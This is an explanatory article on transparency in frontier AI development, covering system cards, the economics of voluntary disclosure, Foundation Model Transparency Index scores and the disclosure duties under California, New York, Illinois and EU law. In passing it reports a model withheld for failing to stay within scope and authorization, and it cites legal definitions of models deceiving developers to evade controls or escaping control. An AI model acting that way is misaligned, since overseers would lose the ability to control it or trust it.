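# Transparency as a lever for managing AI risk: research access, public information and developer accountability

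## What does transparency mean in AI development?

Transparency in AI development means making information about an AI system, and about its developer's conduct, available to people outside the company. Companies disclose some of this information voluntarily, and several governments have also introduced mandated disclosure, a legal duty to publish specified information or report it to an authority. Most of the debate concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their applications, and especially the most capable ones, called frontier models. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. California law sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. New York uses the same figure and, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, counts later fine-tuning as well as the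 original training.

### An example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a reasonable example of who knows what about a new model. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra under its Preparedness Framework. This document is a frontier AI framework, which is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. OpenAI describes a critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. To judge whether Astra met this threshold, the company used public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. So before anyone outside could use the model, OpenAI's staff had the raw test results, the experts' opinions, the training data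 and some experience of running the model themselves.

A ChatGPT user had much less. OpenAI put out a short safety overview, whose findings include that Astra responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, with a link to the full system card. A system card is a document released with a model that reports its capabilities, tests and safeguards. (California law has its own name for the version it requires, a "transparency report".)

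OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, use of the model inside OpenAI, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and deception. It also includes tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But readers can't rerun a private benchmark from its description, and they have to rely on the company's selection of tests.

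Some regulators know more about a model than others. Before launching GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government and, at the government's request, began the release with a small group of trusted partners. Officials elsewhere may have only the system card to rely on.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's systems and steal a patient's records. The patient may never learn that a model was involved. If she does and wants to bring a claim, she needs to know which model it was, whether the company had seen this sort of misuse in testing, which safeguard failed, and when the company's staff found out. System cards mostly aren't written to provide these facts.

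Information asymmetry in AI development means that the developer knows much more about a system's risks than the people those risks affect. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, but in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they both argue that democratic deliberation over AI is impossible if the public, and even many experts, have no idea what the companies are building.

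### What, to whom and in what form

"More transparency" is almost meaningless without details. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) criticizes even the most detailed regulatory frameworks for leaving open what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, reduces the design of a disclosure policy to what developers should disclose and to whom. The form of disclosure also matters, since it can determine whether the facts are usable.

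On the first issue, the broadest answer is "everything". The German information security agency BSI, in a 2024 definition that *MÖVE* (2026) quotes, takes transparency to cover the entire life cycle of an AI system. In practice the proposals and laws deal with about seven kinds of information:

- Training data: where the developer got it and on what terms. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the answer matters to copyright holders, to competitors whom an exclusive licence would shut out, and to anyone worried about child abuse images or deliberately poisoned data in the set.
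- Capabilities: what the model can do, welcome or not. Ball and Kokotajlo would have a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, while keeping to itself how it got there.
- Risk tests: the results, and also the conditions. A test by outsiders means more if one knows how long they had the model, who paid them and what their contract stops them from publishing.
- Safeguards: the measures against misuse and against misbehaviour by the model itself, and the security that keeps thieves away from it.
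- Internal use: what the company does with a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, among other things, the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A disclosure duty that begins at release would not have reached that model at all.
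- Incidents: what has gone wrong. California law uses the term critical safety incident for a serious failure or breach that a frontier developer must report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would add near misses, as aviation does.
- Effects after release: who uses the model, for what, and with what consequences. Developers of freely downloadable models often can't see this themselves, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies hosting the models publish usage figures.

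These two groups of researchers disagree about who should receive the information, though both of their proposals count as transparency. Kolt and colleagues would give government the most, including details of unfinished training runs. Independent experts and other developers would get only the material on risks, incidents and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute information to receive any. The general public isn't among the recipients, so an ordinary user might learn nothing new. Bommasani and colleagues put the public first in many cases, because citizens, journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to spot a technology's harms and because governments have few staff to look for them. They accept a narrower audience, such as an agency or a certified auditor, where the purpose calls for it.

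Some evidence suggests that current transparency practices serve AI builders and policymakers better than users. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. The three groups wanted broadly similar things from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The policymakers came mainly from the researchers' own networks and the users mainly from a paid survey platform, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between users and builders is wide enough to take seriously.

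A developer can be transparent by publishing a standing document (its framework), issuing a report on a particular model or event, or opening the system itself to outsiders. Research access is the permission and technical means for people outside the company to study a system. It ranges from black-box access, where a researcher can only query the model, to white-box access, where the researcher can inspect its internals. Permission matters as much as the technical means because many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that safety research involves. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects researchers acting in good faith from account bans and lawsuits.

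Longer documents are not always clearer. Google released a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report with Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the length but complained that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant. A distinction that *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) takes from David Heald's 2012 work on the properties of transparency applies here. Transparency is nominal when information is published but its audience can't understand or use it, and effective when they can.

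### Explanation, openness and audit

People use "transparency" for at least three neighbouring ideas, and some confusion in the policy debate comes from sliding between them.

Transparency can mean explaining a single output. If a bank's model turns down a loan, the applicant wants to know the reason for that particular decision, and the field of explainable AI works on methods for giving human-readable reasons. Such an explanation doesn't show whether the developer tested the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and even the best system card won't explain why a model gave one strange answer.

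Another is openness, in the sense of releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek's R1. Bommasani and colleagues stress that openness and transparency are related but distinct. Access to weights allows deeper inspection than any query service does, and several kinds of safety research require it. Developers of open-weight models have also tended to disclose more about how they build their models. But a company can release weights without disclosing its training data, its risk tests or its own doubts, and researchers can't simply read these off the weights. A company can also document a closed model in detail. The European Union's AI Act to some extent treats openness as a substitute for transparency, since it exempts open models from its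 transparency obligations unless they pose systemic risk.

The third is audit, an independent check of a developer's claims or practices that draws on non-public information. With disclosure alone, the public has only the company's word. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the problem to Transformer in *We need to know what's happening with AI*, saying that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who reports only to a company's board may well improve the company's conduct without informing the public, and a company can publish a great deal that no auditor has checked.

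### Four arguments for disclosure

Each of the main arguments for transparency is a causal chain that starts with disclosure and ends with less harm.

1. Independent research. A developer publishes its methods or lets outsiders study its model, they find flaws that its own staff missed, and the developer (or another company whose model has the same flaw) fixes them before they do damage.
2. Public information. People learn how a system may affect their lives, so they can avoid it, guard against it or press their representatives for rules, and fewer of them end up exposed to the risk.
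3. Incentives. A company that must show how it handles risk expects customers, investors, journalists and rivals to compare it with others. Carelessness becomes expensive, so it spends more on safety in advance.
4. Accountability. Disclosure leaves a record of what a company knew and what it promised. After an accident, courts, regulators and injured people can use the record to establish responsibility, and the prospect of that makes companies more careful.

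The second argument, that people can learn from disclosed information and act on it, also applies to legislators, though some authors would treat informing officials as a separate argument. Kolt and colleagues list "regulatory visibility" among the goals of reporting, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see California's law mainly as a way of generating evidence. They argue that lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act early, but may leave society unprepared for serious risks if they wait for proof. Requiring disclosure is a useful step lawmakers can take in the meantime.

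Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an instrumental goal, meaning that it should be pursued for what it helps achieve rather than for its own sake. Disclosure gives a company an incentive to act safely only if the information is true, someone reads it, that reader can tell good practice from bad, and the reader can withhold something the company values, such as business, investment or approval. Critics use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that creates an appearance of accountability without changing conduct.

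Even an honest developer can disclose only what it knows, and as Bommasani and colleagues observe, developers alone don't fully understand this technology or its risks. If a company never ran a given test, it has no result to publish. A law could also require the test, but that goes beyond disclosure.

### From documentation to law

The idea began among researchers, who proposed data sheets to describe datasets and model cards to describe trained models. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) traces the model card to a 2019 paper. Governments then sought commitments from developers. In 2023, leading developers told the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called for public transparency, with further detail for trusted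 actors such as their home governments. Binding laws followed, first the EU's AI Act and then California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Similar statutes in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. As of early December 2026, Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

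## Why not leave disclosure to the developers?

The best argument against a mandate is that companies with good news will publish it anyway, and customers will assume that companies that publish nothing have bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this argument in a 1981 paper.

Suppose that companies know the quality of their products, customers don't, and any company can prove its quality if it chooses. The company with the best product discloses, because otherwise customers would assume its product was average. The companies that stay silent are now worse on average, so customers lower their opinion of them, which gives the second-best company a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing, and customers can work out from its silence that its product is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.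 If it worked perfectly for AI, customers would learn nothing from a disclosure law that they couldn't already infer.

### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the argument depends on the audience. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and proving it costs a company 10 in testing, paperwork and legal review. Customers pay what they think a product is worth, so a company whose product has quality q earns q − 10 if it discloses. If it stays silent, it earns whatever customers think a silent company's product is worth.

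Call t the quality at which a company is indifferent between disclosure and silence. Fully sceptical customers realize that the silent companies are the ones between 0 and t, whose average quality is t/2. So:

t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20.

Companies worth less than 20 stay silent, and the other four-fifths disclose. Customers value each silent company at 10, which is the average for that group. On these assumptions a mandate mostly wastes money, because each silent company would have to spend 10 on disclosure and customers would learn only which of them is worth 5 and which is worth 15.

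Now suppose that half the customers are less suspicious and assume that a silent company is simply average, at 50. The other half still work out t/2. A silent company earns the mean of the two valuations:

½ × 50 + ½ × t/2 = 25 + t/4

Setting this equal to the earnings from disclosure gives:

t − 10 = 25 + t/4, so ¾t = 35 and t ≈ 47.

The group of companies that stay silent has more than doubled. Their products are worth about 23 on average, but half the customers are paying 50. Those customers overpay for the worst products on the market, and the companies have no reason to correct them.

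The same algebra gives the cut-off for other cases:

| Customers | Companies stay silent below (disclosure free) | Companies stay silent below (disclosure costs 10) |
|---|---|---|
| All sceptical | 0 | 20 |
| Half assume silent companies are average | 33 | 47 |
| All assume silent companies are average | 50 | 60 |

Cheaper disclosure helps in every row, but with a half-trusting audience a third of companies stay silent even when disclosing costs them nothing.

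### How sceptical are real audiences?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested the theory with a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas full unravelling would have meant revealing almost everything.

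The players' reported beliefs help to explain the result. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, and senders seem to have counted on this.

Receivers made the mistake "in the absence of repeated feedback", however, so audiences may learn if they keep finding out what was withheld. That seems plausible for some qualities of an AI model and much less so for others. A programmer who buys access to a model finds out within days whether it writes bad code, but she may never find out that it would have helped somebody plan a cyberattack. And if a kind of disaster is rare enough, nobody experiences it often enough to learn to distrust a silent developer.

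### What the theory leaves out

Even perfectly sceptical customers wouldn't be enough, because unravelling works only for qualities that customers pay for. If an attacker uses an AI model to steal hospital records, the harm falls on patients, who aren't the developer's customers. If buyers don't care how easily criminals can misuse a model, proving that it resists misuse costs the developer 10 and earns it nothing, so every developer stays silent, including the one with the safest model.

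The example also assumes that disclosure carries the same risk for every company, but it can create legal exposure, which grows with how bad the news is. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored 13 developers, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that a company that reports its model's risks may make lawsuits from injured customers more likely. They also give copyright litigation as a reason for secrecy about training data. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and a settlement that large would make any general counsel hesitate to publish a list of sources. Bommasani and colleagues expect openness to help careful companies in court, since they could point to a public record of good practice. This may be true, but it would do little to help a company whose record is bad.

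Then there are the benefits of disclosure that go to other people. When a developer publishes a new way of testing for dangerous behaviour, rival developers can use the test, academics can improve it and legislators can learn from it. None of them pays the developer, and the rivals may gain an advantage. Wan and colleagues call transparency about these companies a public good, and economists generally expect markets to supply too little of a public good. (Some of what a developer keeps back will be a genuine trade secret, which is a separate matter.)

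### What developers disclose when they have a choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed record of voluntary disclosure in AI. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release. The indicators include whether the developer reveals how much computing power the final training run used and whether it states its policy on suing outside researchers who test the model in good faith.

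For the 2025 edition, seven companies filled in reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two team members then scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could contest the results, and the average score rose by almost 10 points during that stage.

The average across all companies was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (40.69, to be exact).

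The rise between 2023 and 2024 is decent evidence for the voluntary approach. A group of academics who ranked the companies in a league table began asking them to submit reports, and within about seven months the companies had responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

Voluntary reporting has declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined in 2025. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business with corporate customers, and another that its team was too busy. If customers treated silence as bad news, declining to report would lose these companies business.

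The individual scores vary enormously:

| Company | Main customers | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | Rose |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | Rose |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Both | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | Not scored in 2024 |
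| Meta | Consumers | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |
| xAI | Both | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The overall average also fell, but the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the indicators. Of the 100 indicators for 2025, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from old ones, and only 9 are unchanged. Several are also stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The mix of companies changed as well. Without the four newcomers, which all scored badly, the 2025 average would be about 49. Mistral's score may have suffered because it completed its own report in 2024, while the researchers compiled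 it in 2025. That doesn't explain Meta's fall, since Meta submitted a report in both years.

A few of the changes are clear reversals. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training run in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that fewer companies described the stages of their training process than in earlier editions.

The weakest area in 2025 was the make-up of training data, where companies earned 15% of the available points and eight of the 13 earned none. The next lowest scores were for data on how people use the models (25%), the computing power behind them (26%) and their impact after release (29%). No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how often a model had been trained on the answers.

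The most revealing finding for safety is that the companies disclosed more about capabilities than about risks. Twelve of the 13 published test results on what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk test results when they released the model, and only three gave evidence of how well their safeguards worked. This looks a lot like the laboratory game, with companies volunteering the results that help to sell the product.

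### Where the market does work

The companies at the top of the table sell to other businesses. The four with mainly business customers average 68, the seven that sell to both groups average 30, and the two consumer companies average about 23. Four companies are a small sample, and Amazon's 39 hardly fits the pattern, but the theory would predict it. A bank that builds a model into its own products takes on some of the model's risks, and unlike a person who wants help with an essay, it has lawyers and engineers who will ask difficult questions before signing.

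Wan and colleagues take the spread of scores as a sign that secrecy is largely a choice, since nothing about the industry prevented IBM from reaching 95. This is partly right, but a company that has spent far more than IBM on a frontier model has more to lose by explaining how it built it. IBM puts the cost of building its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and Writer gives a similar figure for its own. The researchers also note that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it.

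The total score is also a crude guide to safety, because every indicator counts equally. A developer earns the same point for disclosing a training run's water consumption as for disclosing the results of a risk test. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for computing power but 60% of the points on risks, where the average was 32%. xAI earned none on risks. For someone worried about catastrophic misuse, that difference matters much more than the totals.

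The December 2025 edition of the Index appears to be the latest. It covers models that companies have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and it came out just before California's law took effect. It is therefore a poor description of the industry today, but a useful baseline for what companies did before most of the mandates arrived. A newer measure in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, looks more favorable. Across 39 models, documentation scored an average of 26.9 out of 42 against criteria drawn from the EU's AI Act. However, its questions are too different from the Index's to compare the scores, and the top scorer was a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind.

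### Tobacco and oil

Supporters of mandates often point to industries that kept quiet about harm for decades. Bommasani and colleagues cite two such cases in their advice to California.

By the 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger. In public, the companies paid for statements that stressed uncertainty and backed research bodies that called for further study. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. Federal regulation in 1966 required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this weak wording and against tougher proposals, including a South Dakota bill for a skull and crossbones. The federal rules also overrode stronger efforts by the states. Much of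 what the companies knew came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, with payments estimated at $200 billion or more over the first 25 years.

Oil companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and warned of melting ice caps and higher seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with an accuracy that Bommasani and colleagues put at 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the Institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use, six months after a Stanford engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

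These histories show that companies can withhold damaging findings for decades without the market forcing disclosure. The oil case illustrates the third-party problem particularly well, since most of the people harmed by climate change had no say as customers. But both cases were chosen because the companies behaved badly, so they don't show how common such behavior is. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

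A bigger difference is in what the companies knew. By the 1960s, tobacco companies were hiding a finding that was close to settled. AI developers often don't know how dangerous their models are, and sometimes they say so, as OpenAI did when it announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. The science of testing models is immature, and honest experts can read the same results differently. The early oil research is a closer match because it consisted of projections about harm that nobody had yet seen. Even here, Bommasani and colleagues are inconsistent, calling the companies' internal evidence "conclusive" in one place and the consequences they documented "speculative" in another. If "speculative" is fairer, the lesson for AI is that companies should publish uncertain findings along with their methods, so that others can judge them early.

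The case for a mandate is stronger for AI in another respect. Epidemiologists could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers without a tobacco company's permission, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' own. Outsiders had the evidence, and the companies mainly obscured it. Nobody outside an AI company can test a model that it hasn't released, so the public depends far more on what the company chooses to say.

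Uncertainty also weakens unravelling itself. The theory assumes that every company knows its own quality, so that silence can only mean bad news. Go back to the example, make disclosure free and all customers sceptical, but suppose that half the companies have never run the tests. The silent group now contains these untested companies, with an average quality of 50, plus the tested companies that scored below t. A tested company is indifferent when t equals the average of the whole silent group:

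t = (½ × 50 + ½ × t/100 × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t/100)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t ≈ 41. Any company that tested its product and got a result below 41 can stay silent, and even customers who reason perfectly can't distinguish it from a company that never tested.

Nine companies in the Index published no risk results at release, and an outsider can't tell which of them had bad results and which hadn't tested. A law can help by requiring each developer to state whether it ran a given test, with penalties for lying. A company that didn't run the test then has to say so, and a company with a bad result can't claim it never tested without risking a penalty.

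## What must developers disclose under current law?

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the model for the New York and Illinois laws, requires each large developer to write its own framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish it, follow it and report the results. No law in force requires developers to go through a standard list of dangerous-capability tests and state which ones they ran. The legislature explained its approach by finding that the major developers already published risk frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently, which fits the Index scores.

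### Whom California's law covers

One of the two numbers that determine coverage is a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which applies as soon as a developer starts a run that it intends to take past that figure. Such a run would take about three months on 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little would be a frontier developer, but not a large one.

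Every frontier developer must:

- publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt
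- let employees who work on these risks report dangers and violations without retaliation.

Only large developers must:

- publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it
- add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally
- run an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns.

The basic transparency report contains seven items, none of them about risk: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

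The division between large and small developers matters even more for penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller company that fails to report a critical safety incident breaks the law without facing this penalty. (Employees can still sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.)

### Which risks count

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or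 escaping the control of its developer or user.

This law would probably not help the patient whose hospital records an attacker stole using an AI model, because a human directed the attack, nobody was seriously injured and the damage was presumably well under $1 billion. Most cases of discrimination, fraud against individuals and harm to a user's mental health also fall outside the law's definition.

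The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights, but only if these cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

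### What large developers publish

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or a limit on acceptable risk. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments vague.

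A developer can also weaken its framework. It has to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so outsiders can object, but nobody has to approve the change.

When a large developer releases a frontier model, its transparency report must summarize the assessments it carried out under the framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. This partly addresses the problem of companies not running tests, because a careful reader can notice when the report omits a test that the developer committed to in the framework. Without such a commitment, the reader still can't tell whether the developer skipped a test or withheld a bad result.

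Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what sort of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only the state sees

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries, the incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law.

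OpenAI doesn't have to publish a transparency report for an unreleased model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. If it assessed the catastrophic risks of using the model internally, it would send the state a summary that the public wouldn't see. From January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated.

### What New York and Illinois add

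New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

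Most of the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's. The main additions are:

- Faster incident reports. Developers have 72 hours, and the clock starts once they know enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.
- Registration. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with its owners and contact people, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.
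- A regulator that can ask for more. A new office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York's disclosure duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

The two laws also differ slightly in wording. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster treats the two framework requirements as identical, and in practice they may be, but New York's wording gives a regulator a better basis for rejecting a vague framework. New York's RAISE Act, however, has no whistleblower protections of its own.

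Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits are annual and start in 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

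The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

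The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not judge whether the model is safe, so a developer that perfectly follows a weak framework could still get a clean report.

Law firms disagree about when Illinois will start requiring transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028. The Senate text gives that date only for frameworks and audits, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The difference hardly matters for a developer that already publishes the same report for California.

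### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give regulators and business customers more information than the American laws do, but it guarantees the public less about catastrophic risk. It covers "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models, regardless of the developer's revenue.

Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties. The developer must keep technical documentation about the model, including its training and test results, and hand it over if the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks. It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

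The Commission's template for this summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, among other things. Developers of open models must also publish a summary, because the Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover this requirement. SB 53 has no equivalent, but another California law, AB 2013, requires some disclosure about training data.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Article 55 regulates conduct as well as disclosure. It requires the developer to test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

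The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a framework and, by the time they release a model, a detailed report on its risks and safeguards. They publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, still have to follow the Act and show compliance another way.

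The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
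|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models with a connection to New York | Same thresholds | All foundation models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What is published | Framework and transparency report | Same, plus the regulator's list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Training-data summary; risk summaries in some cases under the Code |
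| What goes only to government | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus registration details | Same as New York | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; full framework and model report under the Code |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
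| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement August 2026 |

### One release, three audiences

Imagine a San Francisco company called Heron, which had revenue of $2 billion last year. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and staff use it internally for four months. In testing, the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, so Heron adds safeguards and tests it again. In December 2026 it releases the model in California and the EU. Heron has signed the EU's Code of Practice in full.

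- The public can read Heron's framework, its transparency report and its training-data summary. The transparency report must summarize the biological risk assessment and its results, but Heron can redact dangerous details. The public doesn't get the raw results or any assessment of the four months of internal use.
- California's government gets a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. Nothing in SB 53 requires Heron to send the state a fuller account of the biological tests than the one on its website.
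- The EU's AI Office gets a notification that the model has passed 10^25 operations, then Heron's full framework and a detailed model report by the day of release. It can also ask for the technical documentation. European companies that build on the model get their own documentation from Heron.

So the AI Office would know much more about this release than Heron's home state would. From January, Heron would also have to register in New York and Illinois and send both states summaries of its internal-use assessments.

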